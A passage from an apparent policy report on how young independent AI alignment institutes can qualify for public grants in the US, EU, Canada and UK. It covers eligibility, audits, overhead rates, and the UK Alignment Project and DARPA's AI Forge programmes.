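As at NSF, an individual call can have stricter eligibility rules than the general ones. For projects that affect the EU's security or strategic interests, the regulation allows it to limit participation to organisations in certain countries and to exclude organisations under foreign control. This could affect a European subsidiary of an American alignment nonprofit, since AI is one of the fields where the EU worries about depending on others.

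### What the European Research Council asks of a host

The European Research Council (ERC), part of Horizon Europe, funds individual scientists to pursue their own ideas. Each applicant needs one host institution rather than a group of partners. The host can be public or private and does not have to be a university, but it must be in the EU or an associated country. ERC Starting Grants, for early-career researchers, are typically worth up to €1.5 million over five years.

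The host signs a letter of commitment before the researcher applies. It agrees to employ or formally engage the researcher for the length of the grant and to provide space and facilities. It must also let the researcher manage the budget, supervise the team, publish independently and seek other funding. The host handles the administration but must not let its own research strategy constrain the project.

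These terms give the researcher a lot of freedom to set the research agenda, and the institute much less. A director who wants to move everyone to a more urgent alignment problem cannot reassign an ERC grantee's team. The researcher can also ask to transfer the grant to another host. An institute that built a department around two ERC grants could therefore lose both the people and the money if the grantees left.

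Association agreements give some institutes better access to EU research funding than to their own government's. The UK joined Horizon Europe in 2024, so a one-year-old London institute that cannot lead a project in an ordinary UKRI call could coordinate a European project or host an ERC grant. Canada's agreement covers collaborative projects but not ERC grants.

### Canada's federal research agencies

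Canada's three federal research agencies fund natural sciences and engineering (NSERC), health (CIHR), and social sciences and humanities (SSHRC). An institution must meet their eligibility rules and sign a common agreement on financial management before it can administer their grants. Each agency keeps its own list of eligible institutions, mostly universities, colleges and, for health research, hospitals.

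Technical alignment research falls mainly under NSERC, which covers computer science. Its Discovery Grants support long-term programmes that researchers design themselves, which would suit an alignment institute. But applicants must hold, or have a firm offer of, an academic appointment at an eligible institution. The appointment must normally last at least three years and allow the holder to do independent research and supervise students. A full-time scientist at a new non-profit cannot meet these conditions through that job alone.

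The other two agencies are more flexible. CIHR can approve research institutes and other non-profits with a mandate for health research, and SSHRC opens some of its schemes to non-profits. These options might help an institute that studies how AI affects patients or workers, but they would be of little use to one that studies the internals of language models.

In Canada, researchers at independent institutes usually gain access to grants by also holding a university post. Many scientists at the Vector Institute, an independent AI institute in Toronto, are also university professors, and their universities can administer NSERC grants while they take part in the institute's work. An alignment institute could do the same, but it would have to hire people a university also wanted to appoint, and the university would control the grant account.

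### A one-year-old institute in each system

Consider, as an example, a non-profit with 20 staff that opened exactly a year ago. It has one completed financial year, one large donor and no previous public grants. The example assumes that it is established under local law in each place in turn, and that a suitable funding call is open whenever it is ready to apply.

In the US, registration might take six weeks, NSF's scientific review could take another six months, and the award a month more, for a total of about eight and a half months. The institute would then be just over 20 months old, with only one full year of accounts. If NSF required two years of accounts, the institute would have to wait for its second year to end and then spend perhaps three months preparing them, so it could not supply them until 15 months after it began to register.

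Under NIH's standard timetable, a grant starts roughly seven to ten months after the application deadline. The EU normally has eight months from a call's deadline to sign the grant. The ERC is slower. It closed its 2025 Starting Grant call in October 2024 and announced the winners in September 2025.

| System | What could stop the institute | Stage | Likely time to a grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | Only one year of accounts | After scientific review | About 8½ months, or at least 15 if NSF insists on two years |
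| NIH | The subject, unless the project concerns health; then its finances and management | Subject at application; management after peer review | About 9 to 12 months |
| Horizon Europe, as partner | Nothing in the general rules | Legal checks after selection | About 8 months from the deadline |
| Horizon Europe, as coordinator | Weak finances, though officials may set conditions instead | After selection | About 8 months from the deadline |
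| ERC, as host | Weak finances, though officials may set conditions instead | After selection | About a year from the deadline |
| NSERC | Not an eligible institution | Before application | No fixed end; a researcher needs an academic post elsewhere |
| UKRI, standard eligibility | No three years of audited accounts | Before application | About three years |

These times apply only if the first proposal is funded, which is unlikely. NSF receives more than 43,000 proposals a year and makes about 8,300 awards, roughly one for every five proposals (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *NSF mandates immediate open access while disallowing grant funds*). Most institutes should expect to apply several times.

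### Screening before the application or before the award

NSERC screens organisations mainly before they apply, as does UKRI under its standard route. NSF, NIH and Horizon Europe do most of their screening after scientific review, though all three require organisations to register first and can limit who may apply to individual calls. UKRI's non-standard route also leaves most screening until after scientific review.

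An institute that passes NSF's scientific review and then fails the financial review has wasted several months and the work of preparing the proposal. NSF estimates that each proposal takes 120 hours to prepare, according to Rock-Torcivia, which is three weeks of full-time work for one person. Hiring for the project during the wait is also risky, because NSF accepts no responsibility for costs before an award. NSF's reviewers have also spent time on a proposal the agency cannot fund.

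Checking finances early means reviewing many organisations that will not win funding. Suppose 100 new institutes want to apply to a funder with NSF's success rate, and a quarter of them would fail a financial review. If the funder checks them first, it carries out 100 reviews and 75 institutes write proposals. If it waits, all 100 write proposals, but only the winners, about 19, need a review. Checking first therefore saves 25 proposals, or 3,000 hours of writing, but requires 81 more financial reviews.

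On these figures, early screening saves time overall only if each financial review takes the applicant and funder less than about 37 hours combined. The limit would be higher if the calculation included the scientific reviewers' hours. It would also be higher for institutes that apply often, since UKRI's approval lasts five years. For a one-off application that needs audited accounts and a dozen policies, late screening probably takes less time.

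For a new institute, though, what a funder requires matters more than when the funder checks it. An institute can improve its accounting system while NSF reviews its proposal, but it cannot meet UKRI's accounts rule until it is three years old, and good accounts will not give its staff the academic posts that NSERC requires. If UKRI applied the same accounts rule at the award stage, a young institute would still be turned down, but only after writing a proposal.

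An American institute can reduce the risk of a late refusal by completing NSF's financial questionnaire before it starts a proposal. It can also begin as a junior partner on a university's grant. Under NSF's rules, an organisation that receives money only through another grantee needs an identifier but not a full SAM registration. The university must assess its partner's finances and ability to do the work, and NSF must approve the arrangement. The institute would gain experience with federal grants, but the university would lead the project and answer to NSF for the results.

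## Audits, financial checks and the recovery of overhead costs

An institute that wins a public grant must show how it spent the money, and the grant may not cover the full cost of the work. Small organisations usually have more trouble with both than universities do, because they have few accountants and little spare cash.

### What an auditor examines

Auditors of public grants test a selection of payments to see whether each was a proper use of the money. They do not judge the quality of the research. In the US they apply the *Cost Principles* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. A cost must be necessary for the project and no higher than a prudent person would have paid at the time. The institute must document it and treat similar costs the same way on every grant. Some spending never qualifies, such as alcohol, bad debts and publicity that only promotes the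 institute. If a cost fails these tests, the institute must refund it with interest.

Salaries are usually the largest cost, so auditors look closely at staff time. The institute's records must reflect the work each person actually did and account for all their paid time, including work for other funders. If a researcher's records show 60% of their time on a federal grant and 50% on a donor's project, the records are wrong because the total exceeds 100%.

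Time records also limit an institute's freedom to change direction. If a researcher leaves a federally funded project to pursue a more urgent question, the institute cannot keep charging that person's salary to the grant. It also cannot move the cost to another federal grant just because that grant has money left.

The rules can permit high salaries. Officials first compare a salary with what the institute pays for similar work on its other projects. If it has no comparable staff, they compare the salary with pay in the labour market where the institute recruits, which for alignment researchers includes AI companies. Officials look closely at large pay rises that coincide with a growing share of federal money. Some agencies, including NIH, cap the salary they will pay.

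For purchases, auditors check whether the institute followed its written rules, compared prices on larger orders and kept anyone with a personal interest out of the decision. For subcontracts, they distinguish between research partners and suppliers. If the institute passes part of its grant to a university as a research partner, it must monitor how the university spends that money. A company that sells the institute cloud computing is a supplier, and the grant's conditions do not normally apply to it.

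Auditors also test internal controls, an organisation's routine safeguards against error and fraud. A common one is that the person who approves a payment cannot also make it. This can be hard to arrange in an institute with eight staff, only one of whom handles money.

### When an institute needs an audit

Under eCFR's *Audit requirements*, a US nonprofit needs a Single Audit for any financial year in which it spends $1 million or more of federal awards. The threshold was $750,000 until recently. It applies to annual spending rather than grant size, so an institute that spends a $2.4 million grant evenly over three years uses $800,000 a year and stays below it. A second grant worth $250,000 a year would take the institute over the threshold. Federal money received through a university partner also counts.

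A Single Audit covers the whole organisation. Under eCFR's *Standards and scope of audit*, the auditor checks the financial statements and the list of federal spending, tests controls and transactions in the main federal programmes, and follows up problems from earlier audits. The White House budget office (OMB) issues a manual for this work. OMB's *Background, Purpose, and Applicability* (2025) limits auditors to six compliance requirements for most programmes and seven for research, and OMB's *Compliance Requirements* (2025) suggests how to test them. An institute whose federal awards all come directly from one agency can ask that agency to approve a narrower audit of its research spending.

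An institute below the limit is exempt from the audit requirement, though officials can still inspect its records. It also cannot charge the cost of an audit to its federal grants, so an institute that spends $900,000 of federal money a year and needs audited accounts for another funder must pay the auditor from other income.

Whether a UK charity needs an audit depends on its total income and assets, whatever their source. In England and Wales, the law has required a full audit of charities with an income above £1 million, or with an income above £250,000 and assets above £3.26 million. The government announced in 2025 that it would raise the £1 million limit to £1.5 million from autumn 2026, so the limit that applies to a charity depends on its financial year. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own limits.

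Most smaller charities can choose an independent examination instead of an audit. The examiner looks for signs that something is wrong with the accounts but gives no opinion on whether they are true and fair. A young institute that hopes to become an independent research organisation should still pay for a full audit, because UKRI asks for audited accounts.

Under the standard Horizon Europe grant agreement, a participant that claims €430,000 or more of EU money towards its costs in a project must send an auditor's certificate with its final claim. The auditor examines the costs of that project, not the whole organisation. Participants in lump-sum projects do not need a certificate, because the EU pays them for completed work without asking them to report their actual costs.

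### How US agencies repay overheads

US agencies pay overheads as a percentage of a project's overhead base, which is its direct costs minus certain exclusions. The Congressional Research Service's *NIH Indirect Costs Policy for Research Grants* (2026) lists the main exclusions under the general federal rules, including equipment, rent, tuition, fellowships, support for participants in events and training, and anything above the first $50,000 of each subaward (money the institute passes to a research partner). Northern Arizona University's *Specific updates to Uniform Guidance* puts the current threshold for equipment at $10,000, so the base includes a laptop but not a large server.

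An institute without a negotiated rate can charge the de minimis rate of up to 15% of this base. It can use this rate indefinitely without justifying it, but must apply it to all its federal awards.

A negotiated rate can be much higher but requires more work. NSF, which negotiates rates for about 100 organisations, asks a first-time applicant to describe its structure, how it separates direct from indirect costs, and how it prepares its figures. The institute must normally submit a new proposal within six months of the end of each financial year, with its accounts and lists of its grants and of the salaries it counts as overhead. If it starts on a provisional rate, it must pay back the difference if the final rate is lower, but NSF adds no money to the grant if the final rate is higher. NSF does not negotiate with organisations that receive its money only through another grantee, so an institute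 that has received NSF money only as a university's junior partner could not negotiate a rate with NSF.

Consider a US alignment institute with $1 million of direct costs on a federal project.

| Direct cost | Amount | Amount in the overhead base |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries and benefits | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Cloud computing | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Travel and supplies | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Subaward to a university | $150,000 | $50,000 |
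| Server | $100,000 | $0 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |

Suppose the project's true overheads are $320,000, or 40% of the base. At the 15% de minimis rate, the institute recovers $120,000 and must find $200,000 elsewhere. At a negotiated rate of 40%, it recovers the full $320,000. Negotiated rates averaged 58% in a study of 354 NIH-funded institutions cited by the Congressional Research Service, but an institute without laboratories would probably have a lower rate.

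On a project of this size, the extra $200,000 would more than cover an accountant's fee for preparing the proposal. On a grant one-tenth as large, the gain would be only $20,000, and the de minimis rate would probably be the better choice. A negotiated rate also helps less when a funding call caps the total award, because every extra dollar of overhead leaves a dollar less for research.

### Cloud computing and the overhead base

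Cloud computing is one of the larger costs of experimental alignment research, and institutions differ on whether they charge overhead on it. In a 2015 presentation, COGR, an association of research universities, described commercial cloud fees as direct costs that carry overhead. Academics were already arguing for a lower overhead charge or none, and the University of Washington had agreed to waive it.

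Other universities followed, including the University of North Carolina, which stopped charging overhead on cloud services such as Amazon's and Google's in January 2023. The university said in *Change in F&A Recovery on Cloud Computing Costs* (2022) that it did so because several funders had restricted the charge and other institutions were waiving it. NSF also lets some computer scientists get cloud computing without overhead through a service called CloudBank.

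A reasonable argument for the waiver is that a cloud provider's price already covers its buildings, electricity and technicians, so a $200,000 cloud bill does not add $80,000 to an institute's own overheads. But the institute still has to manage the account, control access and watch the spending.

If the funder in the example excluded cloud computing, the base would fall to $600,000 and the 15% rate would yield $90,000 instead of $120,000. An institute with a negotiated rate could recalculate it, since $320,000 of overheads is about 53% of the smaller base, but an institute on the de minimis rate could not. Buying a server instead of renting cloud computing would not help, because the server would be outside the base anyway and the institute would have to house, power and repair it.

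### What UK and EU grants leave uncovered

AcademyHealth's *Indirect Cost Reform* (2026), a guide from an American association of health researchers, compares the US system with flat rates and cost-sharing abroad. UK funders use full economic costing, in which the institute adds up the cost of everything a project uses, including a share of its buildings, administration and senior researchers' time. UKRI normally pays 80% of the total, so the institute has to cover the remaining 20% of every cost, including salaries and cloud computing.

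The EU's Horizon Europe programme normally reimburses all of a non-profit's eligible direct costs and adds a flat 25% of most of them to cover overheads. The flat rate does not apply to subcontracted research. Cloud computing normally counts as a purchased service, so the flat rate applies to it. The institute must cover any overheads above the flat rate and any costs the EU does not accept.

The next table applies each system to the same project, with $1 million of direct costs and $320,000 of overheads. The EU calculation assumes that the university is a subcontractor and that officials accept the full price of the server, although they often pay only for the part of its useful life that falls within the project.

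| System | Funder pays | Institute must find |
|---|---|---|
| US, 40% negotiated rate | $1,320,000 | $0 |
| EU, 25% flat rate | $1,212,500 | $107,500 |
| US, 15% de minimis rate | $1,120,000 | $200,000 |
| UK, 80% of full economic cost | $1,056,000 | $264,000 |

On these figures, the UK system leaves the largest gap. AcademyHealth warns against comparing percentages alone, because countries with lower rates often pay for university buildings and salaries separately. UK universities receive a block grant for research that can help them cover the missing fifth, but an independent institute usually has to raise it from donors.

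### Paying first and claiming later

Even a grant that covers every cost can leave an institute short of cash if the funder pays in arrears. Suppose an institute spends a £600,000 grant at £50,000 a month, starting in January, and the funder repays each month's spending six weeks after the month ends. The payment for January arrives in mid-March, when the institute has already spent £125,000.

The first payment reduces the gap to £75,000, but the gap returns to £125,000 by mid-April, just before the next payment. This pattern repeats until the end of the year, so the institute needs about £125,000 of working capital throughout. If the funder took another month to pay, the institute would need £175,000.

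The sum is larger if the grant covers only 80% of the full cost. The project would then cost £750,000, and the institute would spend £62,500 a month and get £50,000 of it back. By mid-December it would have about £269,000 of its own money in the project. The funder would later repay £125,000 of this, but not the other £144,000. An institute with a large donation in the bank could cover this, but one that relies on successive grants would need a loan or a donor willing to advance the cash.

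US agencies can avoid this problem by paying in advance. Federal rules proposed in May 2026 would require a written justification with each payment request, according to *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

### The attempt to cap NIH overheads at 15%

Negotiated rates nearly disappeared from American biomedical research in 2025. On Friday 7 February, NIH announced that it would pay all grantees a flat 15% for overheads, starting the following Monday for new grants and for existing grants to universities. NIH estimated that it would withhold about $4 billion a year. The Departments of Energy and Defense and NSF soon announced similar caps.

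NIH pointed out that many private foundations pay 15% or less for overhead. Supporters of the cap added that the savings could fund more research. Research associations replied that foundations let grantees charge directly for many expenses that federal rules class as overhead, and that foundations rely on buildings and equipment that others have paid for. The first reply is strong because the foundation and federal percentages measure different things. The supporters' argument was also weaker than it sounded, because NIH's claim that it would spend the savings on research contradicted its own public statements, as the district court noted.

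The Association of Independent Research Institutes (AIRI) argued that the cap would irreparably harm its members because many have few other sources of funding. AIRI has an obvious interest in the matter, but independent institutes did have more reason to worry than universities, which can draw on tuition fees and often an endowment. The cap would not have affected a new institute on the de minimis rate at first, but it would have prevented the institute from recovering overhead at a higher rate as it grew.

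Twenty-two state attorneys general and several research organisations sued over NIH's cap on overhead payments within one business day. A federal court in Massachusetts permanently blocked the cap on 4 April 2025, and an appeals court unanimously upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. The judges found that NIH had broken the government's grant rules and a restriction Congress attaches to NIH's annual funding. They did not decide whether a cap would be good policy. The administration did not appeal to the Supreme Court by the deadline, and it dropped its appeals over the other agencies' caps.

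The restriction dates from the first Trump administration, which proposed limiting NIH overheads to 10% of each grant. Congress refused and, from the 2018 financial year, barred the health department from changing how it sets overhead rates. Congress has renewed the ban every year since. Its 2026 funding bills also protected rates at other science agencies and stopped OMB from changing the system (Zhang, 2026, *Congress Pushes Back on Trump Indirect Cost Caps*). NSF formally withdrew its cap in September. Its *Policy Notice* (2026) restores negotiated rates and confirms that organisations without a negotiated rate may charge up to 15%.

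Congress's protection of universities' negotiated overhead rates had the side effect of lowering the NIH rate for small organisations without a negotiated rate. Because the law tied NIH to its older overhead rules, NIH (2026) announced in April that it could no longer apply two recent changes. One had raised the de minimis rate from 10% to 15%, and the other had raised the part of each subaward that carries overhead from $25,000 to $50,000. MIT's *De Minimis Rate for Subawards* now lists a maximum of 10% for NIH and 15% for other agencies' recent awards. Under NIH's rules, the institute in the first example would have a base of $775,000 and recover $77,500, $42,500 less than before.

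Congress must renew its restriction each year, and the president's 2027 budget again proposes the 15% cap and an end to the restriction. The House of Representatives has proposed limiting overhead to 30% of each NIH award, but only for universities that pay the federal tax on large endowments, so the limit would not affect independent institutes.

OMB's proposed grant rules would not change overhead rates, but they would favour applicants with lower rates when proposals are otherwise equal. That might help a new institute on the de minimis rate, but it would also penalise the institute for negotiating a rate that covered its costs. The rules were still a proposal in early December 2026 (McLean, 2026, *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say*).

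### The FAIR model

Ten national research and higher education associations have proposed a replacement for the whole system, called the Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR) model. Droegemeier, Gordon-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *The Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR) Model*, describe how it would work. Institutions would stop negotiating rates and would instead budget all the costs of each project, both the research itself and the support for it, under three headings:

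- research performance costs, such as researchers' salaries, supplies and travel
- essential research performance support, such as research space, data services, regulatory compliance and management of the award
- general research operations, for costs that serve the whole institution, fixed at 15% of the total budget

An institution could calculate each project's support costs in detail or choose a simpler option. Under the simpler option, it would charge 10% of the total budget for facilities and data services and 15% for general operations. It could still add compliance and award management costs separately.

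These percentages apply to the total budget, so they yield more than the same percentages of direct costs would. If an institute has $1 million of direct costs and support makes up 25% of the total, the total is about $1.33 million and the support about $333,000. That is nearly three times what the 15% de minimis rate pays in the first example and slightly more than the 40% negotiated rate pays, and the institute would not have to negotiate. The calculation assumes that the final rules would exclude no costs, as the published description implies.

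AIRI (2025) endorsed the model in October, saying it accounts for the real costs of every type of research institution. The simple option could help small institutes a lot, but nobody has tested the model on real accounts or published an estimate of its cost. Participants at a meeting of 3,200 research administrators asked whether the model would actually be simpler and whether itemised budgets would burden smaller institutions. Because Congress fixes each agency's budget, higher support payments would mean fewer grants. In 2026 Congress asked agencies to study the model but did not let them adopt it.

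### What the checks cost and what they achieve

There is little good evidence on what compliance costs a small research institute. Granted AI's *The Single Audit Threshold Just Jumped to $1 Million* estimates that an organisation saves $15,000 to $35,000 a year when it no longer needs a Single Audit. This is only a rough guide, because Granted AI sells software to grant applicants and gives no source for the figure. An institute above the limit may charge a fair share of the audit to its grants. But an audit is normally an overhead, so an institute on the de minimis rate would usually have to pay for it out of its 15%. In the first example, an audit at the estimated price would take between an eighth and just under a third of the $120,000 the institute recovers.

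Rule changes add to the cost. After NIH reduced the part of each subaward on which overhead can be charged, Harvard's *NIH Update* (2026) told departments that finance staff would review affected awards and move costs between accounts. Harvard has specialists for this, but a small institute would have to pay its accountant for the extra hours or take a researcher away from other work. AcademyHealth cites a count of 110 new federal research requirements between 1991 and 2018, and notes that almost all studies of overhead reform concern universities. Nobody has published comparable figures for independent institutes.

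The checks exist partly because universities have abused the system. In 1991 investigators found that Stanford had included depreciation on a yacht in its overhead charges. The government responded by capping universities' administrative overheads and adding many new rules. Some reformers argue that complying with these rules is now a major cause of high overheads, and that the government should remove rules before it cuts overhead payments.

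The best evidence for the checks comes from research by the accounting scholar Anthony Le and his coauthors, reported in Chicago Booth Review's *How to Make Federal Grant Money Go Further* in October 2026. They studied universities after the government introduced cost accounting standards in 1996. These standards required universities to separate direct from indirect costs and classify them consistently. The cost of research fell, while the number of publications and patents did not observably change. Le attributes the savings mainly to better selection of grants. Clearer accounts helped NIH identify applicants who were likely to spend money on things other than research.

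This is a good argument for consistent accounts, but it does not show that every audit is worth its cost. Publications and patents are also imperfect measures of research quality. The standards now apply only to universities with at least $50 million a year in federal awards, whose finances are very different from those of a 20-person institute.

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 2024 that the national database of Single Audits could not identify organisations that had failed to submit a required audit. If Le is right that the savings came from better selection, an agency could get much of the benefit by asking a small institute to classify its costs clearly before an award, which would cost much less than auditing the whole organisation every year.

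## Public programmes for alignment research and whom they admit

Some governments have programmes specifically for alignment research, with their own rules on who can apply, and the British and American programmes treat independent institutes differently. The UK's Alignment Project accepted non-profits from any country and set no minimum age for organisations, so it was open to young British charities that cannot yet lead an ordinary UKRI project. AI Forge, the American programme, lets only universities and military academies lead its projects, although NSF, which helped to develop it, normally accepts non-profits.

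### Who could apply to the Alignment Project

UK AISI opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025. UK AISI's *How to apply* allowed researchers at any university, start-up, non-profit or independent team worldwide to apply, subject to checks on their organisation. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sorts these organisations into three classes.

| Class | Definition | Usual form of funding |
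|---|---|---|
| Academic institution | Eligible for money from its own country's research funding agency | Grant |
| Non-profit | A legal entity that works for a collective, public or social benefit and is registered as such in its country | Grant |
| For-profit | Primarily a commercial entity | Investment in exchange for shares |

Whether an institution counts as academic depends on other funders' decisions. A one-year-old American research non-profit that NSF accepts would count, but a similar institute in London would not, because UKRI would not yet have approved it. This made little difference in the first round, since the London institute could apply as a non-profit and receive the same kind of grant. A later programme that admitted only academic institutions would exclude it.

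A British institute that wants to use the non-profit class should probably register as a charity first, because a company limited by guarantee without charitable status is not normally registered as working for the public benefit, even if it does. An institute set up as a public benefit corporation would fall into the for-profit class and might have to give an investor part of its equity.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describes the checks on applicant organisations. Officials verify an organisation's legal registration, assess its financial viability and run it through Spotlight, a government tool for screening grant applicants. They can ask for more evidence, and they stop an application if they find financial instability or a risk of fraud. Unlike UKRI, UK AISI does not ask for three years of accounts or a minimum research income in its published rules.

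At least one very young institute, LawZero, won a grant. The non-profit, founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, launched in June 2025, three months before applications closed.

### Employment and the £315,000 limit

The lead applicant must have an employment contract with the host organisation throughout the grant. This excludes most PhD students, though they can work on a project as collaborators. Collaborators can also be self-employed consultants or work elsewhere, but the host pays them and is responsible for them. Researchers with no employer can still apply, and UK AISI usually pairs them with an organisation that will receive and manage the grant. An institute that has not yet registered could start this way, though another organisation would hold its money.

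Organisations that count as "enterprises" under the Subsidy Control Act 2022, the UK's law on state aid to businesses, must also not have received more than £315,000 in grants under the Act's rules for small subsidies over the past three financial years. This limit does not generally apply to universities or non-profits, but an organisation's activities matter more than its legal form. UK AISI gives the example of a research body that sells AI models. An alignment institute that earns income by testing developers' models might also count as an enterprise, so it should ask for a ruling before it applies.

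### What the grant pays for

The Alignment Project pays 100% of eligible costs, whereas UKRI normally pays 80%. Eligible costs include salaries, consumables, minor equipment, travel, and licences for software, data and computing. The grant also covers the share of rent, administration and IT that supports the project. An institute can claim these overheads in one of three ways, one of which uses the institute's own calculation.

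The grant does not cover lobbying, staff training, or equipment that the institute would use mainly after the project ends. It can pay a PhD student for the length of the project but not for a full four-year degree. These limits are reasonable for a project grant, but they mean an institute must find other money to train junior researchers or build its own computing cluster.

UK AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the institute has reported on its milestones. A new institute therefore needs its own cash, about £125,000 in the earlier example of a £600,000 grant. UK AISI may make one advance payment in exceptional cases, but the advance has to appear in the funding agreement, so an institute that needs one should ask before it signs.

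Successful applicants can also get cloud computing from Amazon Web Services and other providers, or dedicated hardware if their work needs extra security. For a small institute that runs experiments, the computing could be worth as much as the cash.

### Control over the results and the plan

The institute owns any intellectual property it creates. In return it gives the Alignment Project a free, worldwide licence to use the work and to pass that right on to others. UK AISI could therefore give a new safety technique to several AI developers at no charge. Most alignment researchers would welcome that, but an institute that hoped to sell exclusive rights would object.

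UK AISI decides case by case whether a project needs approval before publication, depending on the type of project and who funds it. An institute that cares about its freedom to publish should settle this in writing at the start. It will have little room to bargain with UK AISI, which does not negotiate its standard agreement, but other coalition members can set different terms.

Each project has a research sponsor, an expert at UK AISI who helps shape the proposal and then typically talks to the team every month. If a team cannot finish its project, a formal review follows, and the funders can end the grant or ask for some of the money back. A team that wants to drop its plan for a better idea would therefore be wise to consult its sponsor first.

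Under the Alignment Project's rules, the agreement also ends if the lead researcher moves to another university during the project. The researcher would have to apply again and the old host would lose the income, so an institute's budget can depend on one person staying for a year. An ERC grantee who moves can ask to take the grant along.

### Round one

The first-stage application allowed at most 500 words for the problem, 500 for deliverables and 200 for the budget. Officials screened the organisations, and UK AISI's research sponsors then assessed the proposals for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team. Shortlisted applicants spent about four weeks on a full proposal with a sponsor's help. A separate panel then assessed the proposal, and each funder in the coalition could also score it by its own criteria.

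UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Fewer than 8% of applicants succeeded, compared with about one in five at NSF, but nearly 60% of those who wrote a full proposal were funded. The short first stage spared about 700 unsuccessful teams most of the work of applying. It also made open eligibility manageable for the funder, because its experts had to examine only 101 proposals in depth.

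The fund grew from £15 million at its launch to £27 million in February 2026. If all £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000.

UK AISI's announcement does not break down the 60 awards by type of organisation. It describes three of them, one led by LawZero and two by professors at American universities. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* adds two more university projects, bringing Stanford's total to at least three. According to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*, the winners came from only eight countries. The competition was open to everyone, but the awards were evidently not spread evenly. The few awards described are too few to show how independent institutes fared overall.

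LawZero is also an unusual case because Bengio is one of the most cited scientists in the world and UK AISI lists him among the expert advisers who guide the fund's research focus. UK AISI considered conflicts of interest from the first assessment of proposals onwards, and a project from Bengio would have been a strong candidate in any competition. The award is therefore only weak evidence that an unknown non-profit can win funding, though it is good evidence that a new one can pass the checks.

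### The second round that did not open

When UK AISI announced the winners in February 2026, it promised that applications for the next round would open that summer, but they did not. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that the institute is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". A second round in 2026 is almost impossible, since less than four weeks of the year remain.

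UK AISI gives no reason there, but adds that it expects to run "further academic grant programs". The phrase may loosely describe research grants in general. If it means grants for academic institutions as UK AISI defined them in 2025, a new British institute would lose the one programme that had admitted it, while an American non-profit that NSF accepts could still apply. Institutes interested in the next programme should ask UK AISI to keep the separate class for non-profits.

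The gap matters because public money for alignment is scarce. When the fund opened, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared it with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had given to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. By that figure, which uses a much narrower definition than Coefficient Giving's own total for 2024, the UK-led fund was briefly larger than the field's biggest donor. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy was its main funder. An institute that hired researchers expecting a second grant in 2026 would have had to find the money elsewhere.

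### The AISI Challenge Fund

UK AISI opened a smaller scheme, the Challenge Fund, in March 2025. It offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project to universities and non-profits in any country, but not to companies. Its scope was broader than alignment and included cyber-attacks, AI misuse and the protection of AI safeguards against attack. Payment was again monthly in arrears.

The Challenge Fund's timetable, given in UK AISI's *Grants*, allowed two to four weeks for the first stage, about two weeks for the full proposal and up to four weeks for the decision. An institute could therefore have an answer within ten weeks, less time than UKRI needs to approve a new independent research organisation. The scheme would have suited a young institute that wanted a first public grant on its record.

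Applicants also had to offer research that would not happen without the grant. An institute with little money could show this easily, but one with a large private donation would have to explain why it could not pay for the work itself. UK AISI's published timetable covers only 2025, so institutes would need to check whether the fund still takes applications.

### AI Forge

AI Forge is a joint programme of NSF and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. They work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's body for testing AI models. The programme covers three subjects:

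- interpretability, which tries to make a model's behaviour and decisions understandable to people
- AI control, which looks for ways to keep a model's behaviour within limits that people can check
- adversarial robustness, which aims to keep a system working properly when someone attacks it

All three are important to alignment, but the programme's purpose is national security. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) explains that the agency defined the research challenges at a workshop with eight leading AI companies and more than fifteen chief AI officers from the military, the intelligence agencies and other parts of government. DARPA's *AI Forge report* (2026) calls the work the agency wants to support underfunded and under-explored, and offers university researchers access to the largest models and the computing needed to study them.

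On 1 June 2026 DARPA asked US universities to describe what they could contribute. It allowed one response per university, approved by a senior official, and barred academics from responding on their own. It did not invite non-profits. DARPA described year-long projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, with results that all participants could share. It received nearly 130 responses in three weeks.

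Riverside Research, a non-profit, runs the competition. According to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that operates the programme's website, the first round capped each award at $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads, with computing on top. Each university could submit one proposal, on one challenge. The lead researcher and any co-leaders had to be US citizens or permanent residents, but foreign researchers could take part in other roles with government approval.

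### What an independent institute can do in AI Forge

An independent institute can join a university's project as a subcontractor, consultant or industry partner if Riverside Research approves, but it cannot lead one. The published answers to applicants allow co-leaders from other universities but do not mention co-leaders from independent institutes, so an institute should ask before offering one of its researchers for that role.

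The limit of one proposal per university makes even this supporting role hard to get. An institute must first persuade a professor to adopt its idea, and the professor must then persuade the university to choose it over every other AI group's proposal. CU Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* (2026) gives an idea of this process. The university's research office asked its academics for summaries of their work by 16 June and reserved the right to leave any summary out of its response, a decision in which an outside partner would have had no direct say.

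If the project won funding, the money would pass from the government to Riverside Research, then to the university and then to the institute. The university would employ the lead researcher and decide most of the plan. The institute would also have to accept a permissive open-source licence for the results.

DARPA has sensible reasons to work through universities. It wants to link academic talent with the AI companies quickly. It asked universities whether they could handle sensitive government information and sign a subcontract within 30 days, both of which large research offices do regularly.

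But DARPA could have set those conditions for any applicant. A non-profit with experienced administrators can sign a contract in a month, perhaps faster than a university with several layers of approval. NSF's general rules already admit independent research laboratories, so the restriction comes from the design of this programme. The restriction also excludes relevant expertise. Redwood Research introduced AI control as a field of research in 2023, and its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, advises the Alignment Project, yet Redwood could not lead an AI Forge project on AI control.

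In late August 2026, AI Forge's website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. DARPA's programme page still mentioned no awards in October. The first round has closed, and GovSignals expects new calls about every six months. Universities that were rejected or did not apply can apply in a later round, so an institute has time to find an academic partner before the next call.

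### An earlier American programme

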